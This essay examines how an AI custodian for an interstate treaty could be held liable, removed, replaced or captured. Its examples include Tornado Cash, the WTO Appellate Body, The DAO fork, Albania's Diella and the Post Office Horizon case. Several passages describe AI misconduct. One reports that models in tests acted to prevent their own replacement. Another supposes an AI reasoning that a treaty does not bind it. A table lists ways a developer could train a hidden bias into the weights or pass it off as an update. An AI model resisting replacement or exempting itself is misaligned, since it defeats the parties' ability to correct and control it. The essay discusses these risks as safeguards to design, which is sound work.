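They illustrated the danger with the International Tin Council, which governments had created as a separate legal person. The Council borrowed heavily to support the price of tin and ran out of money in 1985. When its creditors sued the member governments, the House of Lords held that the Council alone owed the debts. The creditors eventually recovered part of their money through a settlement. If two states set up an international body to operate their custodian, State A could end up in the same position as those creditors unless the states gave the body enough money to pay for a wrong ruling.

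Waltermann, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, describes three misconceptions about the subject, including the fear that making an AI legally responsible would let others escape responsibility. The law can hold more than one party responsible, as it does when both a driver and his employer are liable for a crash. Whether it would do so for AI depends on the details of the legislation.

To guard against abuse, the A-corp's human owners must disclose their identities, and they can lose whatever they have invested. Courts could also reach the owners' other assets if the owners had given the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or ordered the wrongdoing. Otherwise, Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the new form. A developer could therefore put $50 million into an A-corp that controls deposits worth $20 billion. Unless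 the treaty set a minimum, State A would have to persuade a court that $50 million was too little.

Similar arrangements may already be possible. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) discusses Shawn Bayern's 2014 demonstration that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. Arbel and colleagues report that LoPucki wants to ban businesses run this way because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

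Legislatures disagree too. Idaho and Utah have prohibited legal personhood for AI, while Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to create companies run entirely by AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib write in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the bill would make such a company pay for the harm its agents do but includes no registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners. A victim might therefore be entitled to compensation but unable to work out which company owed it.

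In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years. But humans have always acted for them, and a court could find, question, prosecute and replace those humans. Rajagopalan would apply the methods used for ships, aircraft and lorries to AI agents, including registration, proof that somebody can pay for damage, records that let investigators trace an agent's history, and a power to suspend it.

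This suits a treaty custodian better than personhood does. The two states know who trained and operates their AI, so they can find a defendant without inventing a legal person, but they need a named operator with enough money to pay.

Making the AI a legal person would do even less to condemn anyone. *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) argues that the moral responsibility of corporations is a poor model for that of AI agents. When a court convicts a company, its directors and staff can at least feel ashamed, and the public understands whom the judge is criticising. A company run only by AIs would have owners but might have no human who took part in the decision that led to the conviction.

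### Tornado Cash

The United States has already tried to impose sanctions on software that nobody could change. The software, Tornado Cash, is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain. People deposit cryptocurrency in a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. A cryptographic proof shows that they are entitled to the money without revealing which deposit was theirs, so outsiders cannot easily trace the funds.

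In 2020, the developers gave up their power to change the core programs. After that, the programs would run for anyone who paid the network's fee, and the developers could not stop them or block particular users.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022. It said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash's programs, but the programs kept running.

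Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favour. The sanctions statute allows the government to block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or prevent anyone else from using them. It left Congress to fill any gap in the statute. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

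Prosecutors also pursued the people who wrote the software. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In the United States, a grand jury indicted Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in 2023. The prosecution relied heavily on the parts of the service that the founders still controlled, such as the website many customers used to reach it. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, a group that campaigns for the industry, describes the software as a tool for financial privacy and the case as part of a wider debate over what developers are liable for.

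On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions (Mayer Brown, 2025). In March 2026, prosecutors asked to retry him on those two charges in October (The Block, *US prosecutors seek October 2026 retrial for Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm*, 2026). Judge Katherine Polk Failla has since set the retrial for 26 April 2027 because she had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026).

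Parties to a treaty might want a custodian that can't be changed, so that nobody can tamper with it. Users wanted Tornado Cash to be unchangeable for the same reason. But this also prevents anyone from correcting the custodian, and leaves no owner for a court to give orders to. The authorities can then pursue only the people who built it, who may no longer be able to do anything about the harm.

The comparison has limits. The ruling concerned the meaning of "property" in American sanctions law and did not place software beyond the law in general. An AI custodian would also need a data centre, electricity and a feed of meter readings, all of which somebody owns. A court could issue orders to those owners, provided they were in a country where it had authority.

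### Making the deploying state answer

When an AI agent works for a single government, an obvious solution, which *Treaty-Following AI* recommends, is to treat the agent's acts as the government's own. Without such a rule, a state whose agent breached a treaty might be held responsible only for failing to take reasonable precautions, and for nothing if it had taken them.

The argument rests on the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its official bodies, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is also responsible for the acts of others under its instructions or control. The general rules of attribution do not require proof that anyone in government intended the breach. An agent that runs on a state's computers,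 follows that state's orders and stops when the state cuts the power fits these rules fairly well.

One obstacle is the Commission's commentary, under which an act of state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". *Treaty-Following AI* replies that the word "some" leaves room for AI agents, since people configure, deploy and instruct them. The paper also argues that a state can control an AI agent that might break the law without orders, because it can stop the agent in the middle of an operation, whereas it controls human agents mainly through the threat of consequences. This is plausible as long as the state notices in time. The safest course would be to specify in the treaty that each state is responsible for its AI agents, so that no tribunal has to settle the question afterwards.

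Giving the agent legal personhood would make it harder to hold its state responsible. If the agent were a person in international law, its government could say that the agent, not the state, had broken the treaty. Even companies generally lack that status. Personhood would also raise the awkward question of whether the agents should be parties to the treaty.

Clear attribution would also help prevent an AI agent from exempting itself from a treaty. An agent that is good at legal reasoning might conclude that it may do as it likes, because a treaty binds only states and the agent is neither a state nor part of one. A clause naming the agents to which the treaty applies would mostly close this loophole.

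Attribution helps only after someone has detected the breach and traced it to the right state. If an agent misses a payment the treaty requires, the other side will soon notice. A cyberattack is much harder to trace, and a breach inside a state's own computer networks might stay hidden for years.

The available remedies are also limited. International law requires a responsible state to restore what it took, pay compensation or make amends in some other way, such as an apology. It does not provide for fines on top of compensation. The Commission once proposed a category of state crimes but left it out of the final articles. A state has little reason not to break an obligation if the worst it expects is having to return what it gained.

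### When two states share one custodian

Attribution is much less useful for the AI in the running example, because it works for both states. If the AI harmed a third country, perhaps by publishing the secrets of a laboratory there, that country could reasonably hold both states responsible. Under the Commission's articles, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the victim may pursue any of them but may not recover more than it lost. Nauru did something similar when it sued only Australia over damage from phosphate mining, although Australia had governed the island together with Britain and New Zealand. The International Court of Justice allowed the case to proceed in 1992, and Australia settled the following year.

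State A is in a different position because it is one of the custodian's principals. If the AI's acts count as those of both states, State A is partly responsible for its own loss. If the tribunal asks who controlled the AI, State B can point out that any change to it required both states' signatures, so neither state controlled it alone.

State A's best claim is probably that State B has no right to the $10 billion it is holding. State A would not have to show that State B, the developer or the AI did anything wrong, so nobody would have to resolve the philosophical problem of blame. The treaty could require the recipient of a deposit to return it if the commission annuls the ruling within a fixed period, say two years, and could require the money to stay in escrow during that period.

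The delay would weaken the deposit as a punishment for real breaches, since the offender could spend two years contesting the ruling. It would also not deter anyone from tampering with the AI to bias it, because if the only consequence is that the money is returned, the tamperer loses nothing by trying.

### Suing the developer for a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It requires manufacturers to pay for certain kinds of damage caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

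The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise from software updates under their control. These rules would help anyone trying to prove that a developer's model was biased.

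But State A could not use them, because only human beings can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. The loss of an escrow deposit is purely financial, so the directive would not cover it even if a private individual had owned the money. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

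State A would therefore have to rely on its contract with the developer, national laws about negligence and fraud, or the treaty. The two states could copy the directive's rules on evidence into a contract and apply them to financial losses. A developer would probably not accept unlimited liability for two deposits worth $20 billion, and the states would have to decide how much liability to demand.

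### How large would the penalty have to be?

Suppose a developer could gain $2 billion by secretly tilting the custodian towards one state, and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught. If the company cares only about money, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain:

0.25 × penalty ≥ $2 billion

The penalty must therefore be at least $8 billion. If the company has to hand back the $2 billion when caught, the additional fine must be at least $6 billion. A total penalty equal to the gain would leave the company with an expected profit of $1.5 billion.

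Many firms could not pay $8 billion. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, because a court cannot collect more than the defendant owns. If the developer has $3 billion in total, including the proceeds, it will treat a fine of $8 billion or even $80 billion as a fine of $3 billion. Its expected loss is then $750 million, so the scheme is still worth $1.25 billion to it.

The parties could require the developer to place $8 billion in escrow before it started work. If tying up that much capital cost 5 per cent a year, the arrangement would cost $400 million a year, which the developer would pass on to the states. An honest company would also worry about losing the money through a wrongful conviction, and even a 1 per cent chance of that is an expected cost of $80 million. Some of the most careful developers might refuse the job.

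Replaying cases with the names swapped could reduce the necessary penalty by making the developer more likely to be caught. If the chance of catching it rose from 25 to 80 per cent, the penalty would fall from $8 billion to $2.5 billion, which the $3 billion company could pay. If a scandal would also cost the developer's other business $1 billion in lost customers, the court would need to take only $1.5 billion.

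Prison can deter people whose company could not pay. A chief executive who would risk her shareholders' money might not risk ten years in prison. But the country where she lives would have to prosecute or extradite her, and that country may have benefited from the biased ruling.

A government might also pay far more for a favourable ruling than a developer could earn in other ways. If State B offered the developer $6 billion to help it win State A's deposit, the fine needed to deter the developer would rise to $24 billion at a 25 per cent chance of detection. State B could still gain $4 billion, and if it controlled the courts where the developer kept its assets, it could prevent anyone from collecting the fine.

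## Can an AI custodian be removed and replaced?

If State A cannot collect a fine large enough to deter another biased ruling, it may settle for permanently removing the AI custodian. Removal doesn't require money or proof of who was at fault, but somebody must have the power to do it. If State A can replace the custodian whenever it likes, it can do so just before a ruling it expects to lose, and the treaty no longer binds it. But if nobody can replace the custodian, both states must accept its faults.

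*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that very stable AI institutions might preserve something valuable, such as liberal democracy, but could also threaten humanity's future if their values were badly chosen and too rigid. It mentions an intermediate possibility, an institution whose values would stay fixed unless certain people changed them. The parties would then have to decide who those people are.

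### Whoever can dismiss the custodian

In December 1985, the United States Congress tried to bind itself to a balanced budget. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, automatic spending cuts would follow, half of them from defence. Congress gave the job of triggering the cuts to the Comptroller General, who runs its audit office. He reviewed forecasts from the White House and congressional budget offices, then reported how much to cut from each programme. The president had to order exactly those cuts unless Congress found other savings in time.

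The arrangement lasted less than seven months. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not have this job. The president appointed him, but Congress could remove him for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. The majority reasoned that an officer has to obey whoever can remove him, not whoever appointed him. Congress did not need to use the power, because an official who wants to keep his job is already in a state of "here-and-now subservience". The U.S. Constitution does not let Congress carry out the laws it passes, so Congress could not control the official who did.

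The Court found that the Comptroller General had to judge facts and interpret the Act, so it rejected his defenders' argument that his task was mechanical. An AI that decides whether four training runs count as one also has to judge facts and interpret rules.

In dissent, Justice White argued that Congress would find it harder to dismiss a Comptroller General than to impeach him, because dismissal required a specified cause and the president could veto it. The majority answered that a word like "inefficiency" could cover almost any disagreement, and that two-thirds of both houses could override a veto. Neither side had evidence that a Comptroller General had ever skewed a forecast to please Congress. The majority inferred his dependence from the statute and from past holders of the office who had called themselves agents of Congress. Alter's finding that international judges mostly withstand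 such threats suggests that this inference is too hasty when officials have strong professional norms.

The case also shows why parties want to keep the power to dismiss a custodian. Congress had chosen the Comptroller General to guard against bias in the White House's budget office, and the lower court doubted that Congress would have passed the automatic cuts if it could not remove him. Two rival states would probably be just as reluctant to appoint an AI they could never dismiss. Once the Court had ruled, a fallback in the Act took effect, under which the cuts needed a vote by Congress, the body the Act was supposed to restrain.

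An AI that does not care about keeping its post has no reason to please whoever can dismiss it. Developers cannot assume this indifference, since models in some tests have acted to prevent their own replacement. Even if the AI is indifferent, a state that can dismiss it and choose its successor can keep replacing it until one rules in the state's favor. Everyone would notice if a state dismissed one human arbitrator after another, but it could try its case on fifty AI models in private and then propose the one it liked best.

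The parties could make some use of the AI's indifference to dismissal by letting a dismissal take effect only after all pending disputes have ended. A human arbitrator would still be under threat of dismissal while deciding those disputes, but the threat would not affect an indifferent AI's decisions. However, the operator would still fear losing its contract, and a faulty AI would finish the case in which its fault was discovered.

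### An empty bench

A state can also disable a custodian by blocking the replacement of members who leave, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. The body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. WTO members must agree by consensus to start filling a vacancy, so any one of them can block it. The Obama administration blocked some reappointments but let other people take the seats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. The Trump administration blocked appointments as terms expired, and the Biden administration continued the policy. By 11 December 2019, the body had too few members to hear a case.

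A government that loses before a first-level WTO panel can now keep the ruling from ever taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal. Governments had done this 26 times by the end of March 2025, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body* by Japan's trade ministry (METI).

The United States has benefited from this itself. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes a case that China brought against American tax credits for clean energy projects, which were larger if the projects used American steel and components. The United States did not dispute that the extra credits broke the trade rules. Its only defence was that the credits protected public morals, which a panel rejected on 30 January 2026. Less than a month later, the United States appealed to the body it had disabled.

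The American complaint against the Appellate Body is serious, however. The United States argues that the body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Members had few other ways to correct such mistakes, because rejecting a ruling required a consensus that included the winner. The United States therefore used the one power it could exercise alone, blocking appointments, which took the custodian away from every other member. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that a proposal from 132 members to start filling the seats failed for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026.

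Governments have also used the dispute system much less. METI counts 105 requests for consultations, the first step in a dispute, from 2015 to 2019, and 38 in the next five years, though the pandemic may explain part of the fall. In April 2020, some members set up a substitute that sends appeals to arbitrators, but it binds only the governments that join. By March 2025, it had 27 participants, counting the European Union as one, but the United States had not joined.

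An AI custodian has no term of office, but its licence or security certificate may expire. If both states have to approve a renewal, either can leave the post vacant by refusing. If the old AI stays until they agree on a new one, a state that it favours has no reason to agree. West Germany's 1949 constitution deals with a similar problem by letting parliament dismiss a chancellor only if it elects a successor at the same time. This prevents vacancies but protects a bad chancellor when opponents cannot agree on a replacement. The two states could instead let an outsider, such as the head of an arbitration court, choose the next AI if they have not agreed within 90 days.

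The joint commission that hears complaints about the AI has the same weakness. A state that has lost its deposit could file a complaint and then refuse to appoint its commissioners. If the money has to stay in escrow until the commission decides, it will stay there indefinitely. The treaty would need a deadline after which the bank pays out even without a decision.

### The DAO and the split of Ethereum

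Parties who distrust each other this much might prefer a custodian with no members to appoint and nobody in charge. Ethereum, the blockchain on which Tornado Cash runs, seemed to offer this in 2016. Its website promised that programs would run exactly as written, without interference from third parties.

The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund made of such programs. In May 2016, investors put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $150 million. They were to vote on which projects to fund. Anyone who disagreed with the majority could move their share into a new child fund with a function called "split". The DAO's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

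When an investor split off, the code mistakenly sent the money before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June, an attacker exploited this with a program that called the split function again each time a payment arrived, so it could withdraw the same balance repeatedly. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, announced the attack in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) while it was still going on.

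The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million at the time, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*. But the child fund's rules prevented withdrawals for about 27 days, which gave everyone else time to respond.

A group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining money out of the attacker's reach. Developers then prepared to freeze the stolen ether, but dropped the plan when researchers found that attackers could exploit the freeze to clog the network. That left a hard fork, a change of rules that splits a blockchain in two unless everyone adopts it. The new rules would move the ether to a contract from which the DAO's investors could reclaim it.

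Opponents objected that the attacker had only done what the code allowed, and that a network that reversed one transaction could reverse others. Supporters replied that nobody had meant to agree to a theft. The Ethereum Foundation funded much of the network's development, but Wilcke (2016) wrote on its behalf in *To fork or not to fork* that neither it nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. The fork won an online poll that weighted votes by how much ether each voter held, but the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether.

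The fork took place on 20 July, at the 1,920,000th block of transactions. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) reports that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 per cent of miners, who ran the computers that added new blocks, adopted it. Investors had reclaimed about 4.5 million ether by the time he wrote. Six days later, in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), he announced that the foundation would use its resources to support the new version.

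The foundation could not force anyone to accept the fork, but its developers had a great deal of influence. They lobbied for it, as Fortune (2016) reported. They also wrote the software that most people ran, which adopted the fork by default. Anyone who wanted to keep the old rules had to start the updated program with an option that opposed the fork.

A minority stayed on the version where the attacker kept the stolen ether, which became known as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ordinary ether before the split owned the same number of coins on each version. Ethereum Classic had far fewer computers protecting it, and in 2019 and 2020 attackers rewrote parts of its history.

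The programs worked exactly as promised for as long as the people running the network wanted them to. An AI custodian would depend on far fewer people. If each state held a copy of the model and its records, State A could restart it from before a disputed ruling, while State B carried on with the original. Each would claim to have the real custodian, and two parties could not produce an 85 per cent majority to settle the matter. The states also could not each keep what they wanted, as the two groups of Ethereum users did, because the $10 billion exists only once and the bank holding it would have to choose which AI to obey.

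### Who holds the keys

The states can prepare for the AI custodian's removal by agreeing in advance whose instructions the bank must follow. If the bank pays out only on rulings that carry the custodian's digital signature, removing the AI means ordering the bank to stop accepting that signature. The old model may keep running, but the bank will no longer pay out on its rulings.

Several people can share the power to order that an AI custodian be removed and replaced. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published one method in 1979. Two people can share a secret number if each is given a different point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Neither can learn anything about the number from one point, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but together they can draw the line and find the number. Five people can share a number in the same way, using a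 curve that takes five points to determine. Newer methods let the holders sign an order together without assembling the secret in one place.

If there are n keys and removal requires k of them, any k holders can remove the custodian. Any n − k + 1 holders can block its removal, because if they refuse, only k − 1 keys remain. The table applies this to the running example. In the last row, each state has two keys and neutral outsiders have three.

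| Rule | Keys to remove | Keys to block | What one state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | Dismiss the AI before a ruling it expects to lose |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | Keep an AI that favours it |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | Dismiss the AI with all three outsiders, or keep it with one |

The 1-of-2 rule leaves neither state bound, and the 2-of-2 rule protects a bad custodian. The 5-of-7 rule is a compromise, though it leans heavily towards keeping the AI. Suppose that each outsider has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly siding with State B, independently of the others, and that State A always votes correctly. The chance that State B gets all three, and so removes a good custodian, is

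0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

The chance that it gets at least one, and so keeps a bad custodian, is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49 per cent

With a 4-of-7 rule, State B needs two outsiders either to remove the AI or to keep it, and the chance of each mistake is about 10 per cent. The choice between the rules depends on which mistake would do more harm. If the commission can annul bad rulings, the states can tolerate a doubtful AI for a while, and 5 of 7 looks reasonable. If a ruling is final, they should worry more about a bad custodian and choose 4 of 7.

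How the keys are divided matters as much as their number. If each state had three of the seven and an outsider had one, either state could block removal, so the 5-of-7 rule would protect a favoured AI just as the 2-of-2 rule does. If outsiders had five, they could remove the AI against the wishes of both governments. The treaty should probably also let the two governments remove it whenever they both want to, since they could agree to end the treaty anyway.

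The outsiders are human officials, with all the weaknesses that made an AI attractive. At the $400,000 threshold from the bribery example, State B could protect an AI biased in its favour with a single bribe under the 5-of-7 rule. Holders also die, resign and lose their keys. Three missing keys would make removal impossible under that rule, and one would be enough under 2 of 2. Somebody therefore has to appoint new holders, and if both states must consent to the appointments, either can disable the procedure by refusing.

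### Replacement that nobody voted for

Voting rules are of little use if the AI can change without a vote. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can replace it with a new version under the same name. The operator may also revise the model's standing instructions or the database it consults. Each change may look like routine maintenance, but together they can produce a custodian that neither state has approved.

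The sealed processors described earlier would reveal many of these changes, if the signed fingerprint covers the weights and instructions as well as the software. The bank could then refuse rulings from any version the states have not approved. But every fix would need approval too. If an engineer discovers a trick that fools the model, a state that hopes to use the trick can refuse to approve the fix.

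The states could agree that small repairs don't need a vote, provided they can tell a repair from a replacement. One way is to give the old and new versions the same 1,000 invented disputes. Suppose the versions rule differently on 20 of them, and 18 of those changes help State B. The new version is then probably more favourable to State B than the old one, even though only 2 per cent of the rulings changed. If each change were equally likely to help either state, at least 18 of the 20 would help State B only about once in 5,000 such tests. State B may reply that the old version was biased against it and that the update corrected this. The test cannot settle that argument, but both states would know from the result that they need to have it before the new version takes over.

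Freezing the model avoids unannounced changes, but the developer may still withdraw it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because many had complained. GPT-4o had ignored sympathy for the defendant in Posner and Saran's war crimes case. States that had chosen it for that reason would have had to test a replacement once it was permanently withdrawn.

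A contract could require the developer to keep the old version running, or to leave a copy of the weights with a neutral party. Developers treat their weights as trade secrets, so they would charge a lot for this or refuse. The states could instead choose a model with publicly available weights, which nobody can withdraw, but then attackers could practise their attacks on private copies.

### Nobody else to appoint

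Dismissal is a credible threat only if the parties have a replacement ready. Suppose it would take two years and $300 million to test another developer's model, agree on it and connect it to the meters. The current developer could raise its price by almost $300 million before the states would save money by leaving. It could also neglect its work for some time without much fear of losing the contract. The US government gave its defence department six months to phase out Anthropic's Claude, even though competing models were on sale. Two rival states would also have to agree on the substitute.

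The developer could also withdraw before the states decided to remove its model. It might go bankrupt, decide that the work was bad for its reputation, or be ordered by its own government to stop serving one of the states. The states could reduce this risk by paying a second developer for a model that decides every dispute alongside the first and is ready to replace it. The commission could then examine the cases on which the two models disagreed. This might double the running costs, but they would still be small compared with the deposits. The second model would be less useful if it came from the same country as the first, because one government could then cut off both.

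Human arbitrators are the other possible replacement, but people lose skills they stop using. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline. But the doctors were still examining patients regularly, whereas treaty arbitrators replaced by an AI might not decide a real case for ten years.

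The states could keep a small human panel practiced by having it decide perhaps twenty invented disputes a year, with access to the real meters and the technicians who maintain them. Its members would need to decide each dispute before seeing the AI's decision, or they would probably learn to agree with it. A panel of ten costing $5 million a year would be cheap insurance for $20 billion in deposits, but it would be easy to cut from the budget after several years in which the AI had worked well and nobody had needed the panel.

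## Does capture end, or does it move to developers and operators?

A state that can quietly change how the AI custodian decides cases does not need to dismiss it. A briber would approach the people who build and run the AI, so appointing an AI custodian reduces corruption only if those people are harder to corrupt, or easier to catch, than the judges and inspectors it replaces.

### What capture means

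George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, argues that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a dozen firms while costing each customer a few dollars. The firms therefore organise and offer politicians votes and money, while the customers hardly notice.

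Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where many farmers owned them, and where railways mostly carried goods over distances too long for lorries to compete.

A regulator can be captured because its staff hope for jobs in the industry or depend on it for information, even if no one takes bribes or breaks the law. In the same sense, a custodian is captured when it serves a private or partisan interest instead of the commitment, whatever the reason.

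Under a cap on AI training, the laboratories that want to train larger models care most about how the custodian interprets the rules. They are also the organisations best able to build the custodian. Unless the parties find a capable developer with no stake in the cap, the company that trains their custodian will have a reason to want it to be lenient, even if nobody offers the company any inducement.

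### Where people can steer an AI custodian

People can influence the AI's rulings at eight points. One is the written principles, a document that describes how the model should behave and that the developer uses in training. Some companies call it a constitution. The last row of the table covers the system that carries out the AI's decisions, which is the bank in the running example.

| Control point | Who holds it | What somebody could do there | What might reveal it |
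|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone whose text it collects | Slant how the model reads a clause | Complete records of the data, if the developer keeps them |
| Written principles | The developer | Add an exception that suits one side | Comparison of published versions |
| Weights | The developer, and anyone who can alter the copy in use | Train in a hidden preference | A changed fingerprint, but only if the change comes after approval |
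| Standing instructions | The operator | Tell the model to trust one side's experts | Logs that outsiders can read |
| Input data | The two states and the technicians who maintain the meters | Falsify or omit readings | Comparison with electricity use or chip shipments |
| Hardware | The chip maker and the owner of the data centre | Run a different program from the approved one | Physical inspection |
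| Updates | The developer and the operator | Pass off a bias as a repair | Trying both versions on the same cases |
| Carrying out decisions | The bank and the country where it operates | Refuse, delay or divert the payment | The state that is owed the money will notice |

Human courts have some of these weak points too. A clerk can lose a document, a witness can lie, and a bank can refuse to pay. But a developer can change how a model decides every later case by changing its weights, whereas nobody can directly alter how a judge thinks.

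Control may be less dispersed than the table makes it look. One company could choose most of the training data, write the principles, train the weights and issue the updates. If it also operated the model, it would control five of the eight points.

The parties can also monitor the operator much more easily than the training. They can watch the operator from the day the treaty takes effect, but anyone who biases the training does so earlier, perhaps before the treaty exists, and a sealed processor's signature would not reveal the bias.

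### Albania's AI minister

In January 2025, Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched a chatbot called Diella to help people use the government's online services. AKSHI wrote the scripts that guide Diella's answers, and the underlying models came from OpenAI through Microsoft's cloud. AKSHI was therefore Diella's operator, although it did not train the models.

On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (Akin Gump, 2025) reports that Diella would assess every bid objectively and help make Albania a country where tenders are "100% free of corruption". Rama also promised that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana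 Times, 2025).

The president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so Albanians knew whom to blame if it failed. But the decree also gave him control over a check on his own government's tenders.

Three months later, on 16 December, the country's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced measures against eight people in an investigation of AKSHI's own tenders. The agency's director and deputy director were put under house arrest, and prosecutors were seeking two businessmen who allegedly led the scheme, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

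The investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that the group chose winners in advance, inflated prices and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals. Some of the agency's contracts were state secrets, which would have made them harder for outsiders to question.

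None of these allegations involves tampering with Diella. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, and in August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee procurement, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By then, prosecutors had charged the two officials but had not indicted anybody. According to Charter 97, the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had credited Diella with more efficient and impartial procurement decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with a role that was still largely planned.

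Police arrested one of the two businessmen on 26 August. In September, a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state intelligence service, whom prosecutors suspect of helping the businessman while he was on the run. She denies the accusations, according to Gazeta Jon's *Ergys Agasi, ‘koordinatori’ me ndikim në majat e pushtetit* (2026). Tirana Times' *Albania’s Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* (2026) reports that by November prosecutors were considering organised crime charges against her.

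Rama has gone ahead with his plans. On 17 November, he presented a centralised purchasing system that Diella is to oversee, according to 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

If the allegations are true, bidders did not need to corrupt an AI, because they could reach the people who ran the agency behind it. Those people might one day have had power over Diella's instructions and data as well. The case shows that Rama's promise covered only the software. Diella had not taken charge of tenders, so we cannot tell from the case whether they would be cleaner or dirtier with an AI in charge. Human prosecutors uncovered the suspected scheme, and the alleged violence targeted competitors who complained, the people any system of fire alarms depends on.

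### The Post Office and its supplier

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as their own businesses, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. Faults in the software made it show shortfalls that did not exist. Over about sixteen years, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters and others of theft, fraud and false accounting, mostly in cases that the Post Office itself prosecuted.

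For years the Post Office insisted that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely. In December 2019, the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could do so without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The finding mattered to the defendants because prosecutors had usually assumed that only people in the branch could have caused the loss.

English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults, so a defendant had to challenge a system that only the accuser and its supplier could examine. State A would be in a similar position if it had to prove that the AI was biased while the developer kept the weights and the operator kept the logs.

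In 2012, the Post Office did hire forensic accountants, Second Sight, to inspect Horizon. They reported defects the following year, and the Post Office ended their contract in 2015. A former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, publicly described the remote access that same year, and several hundred sub-postmasters later won their case in the High Court. In 2024, Parliament passed legislation quashing hundreds of convictions.

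The harm in the Horizon case came from faulty software and from an institution that defended it. It was not a case of bribery, and the court did not find that Fujitsu had used its access to frame anyone. But the Post Office's interest in Horizon's reputation was enough to keep that access, an important control point, out of sight for well over a decade. A developer that sold the same model to thousands of customers would have a similar interest, as would a government that had just persuaded its parliament to trust an AI with $10 billion.

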